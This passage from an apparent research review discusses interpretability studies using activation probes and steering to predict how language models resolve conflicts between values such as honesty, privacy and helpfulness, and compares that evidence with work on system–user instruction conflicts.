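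They were also weakest on the pairs most like moral dilemmas. Pairs that involve helpfulness or the user's autonomy aligned well with the common axis, so the axis may largely reflect how far the model goes along with the user. Alignment was much weaker for six other pairs, which set protective values such as honesty, privacy and fairness against each other. On these six pairs, the judge found a clear winner in only 46% of the three Qwen models' responses, compared with 81% for the main ten. When Che and Wu extrapolated from the main ten pairs to honesty against privacy, they got the order wrong in 88% of resamples on Qwen2.5-14B.

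Che and Wu predict the model's choice from the prompt alone for only three pairs of values, and in each pair, one value (helpfulness or autonomy) is roughly what the user wants. They therefore haven't shown that activations predict the choice between, say, honesty and privacy before the model answers.

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral scenarios in four written steps, and another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks for each step. The framework with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time. Linear probes on the activations of two models in the 70-billion-parameter class predicted this division of points with 17% to 22% less error (KL divergence) than a baseline that used only the step number. The probes may be detecting words such as "duty" that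 the model has just written, and they don't predict its final judgment.

Outside ethics, *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before two small reasoning models had written any reasoning, probes on their activations predicted with over 90% accuracy whether they would call an external tool. Steering with vectors from those activations affected the decision, while vectors from an unrelated true–false task flipped no decisions. Whether a request needs a tool is often obvious from its wording, so high accuracy is easier to achieve there than in a moral dilemma. The unrelated-vector control would be just as useful for moral choices.

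### How this compares with system–user conflicts

The evidence on dilemmas between two moral considerations is weaker than the evidence on system–user conflicts, mainly because of how responses are labeled. A program can check whether a reply is JSON, but in a value conflict a judge model has to decide which value the response preserved. When Che and Wu rejudged 1,000 responses with a different rubric, 98.6% of the labels stayed the same, but they used the same judge model both times.

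Che and Wu's results seem to generalize somewhat better than those for instructions. The outcome probes that Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained on one category of demand scored close to chance on other categories, while Che and Wu's composed predictions for unseen pairs of values scored clearly above chance. The two studies used different measures and different tokens, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Che and Wu also steered eight pairs of values and compared the effect with random directions, while Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered four conflicts and did not test random directions. Each steering result comes from a single model.

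Neither literature has established a presence signal. The conflict score is an attempt at one, but its correlation with varied choices is poor evidence that a model registers a moral conflict until someone controls for wording and difficulty.
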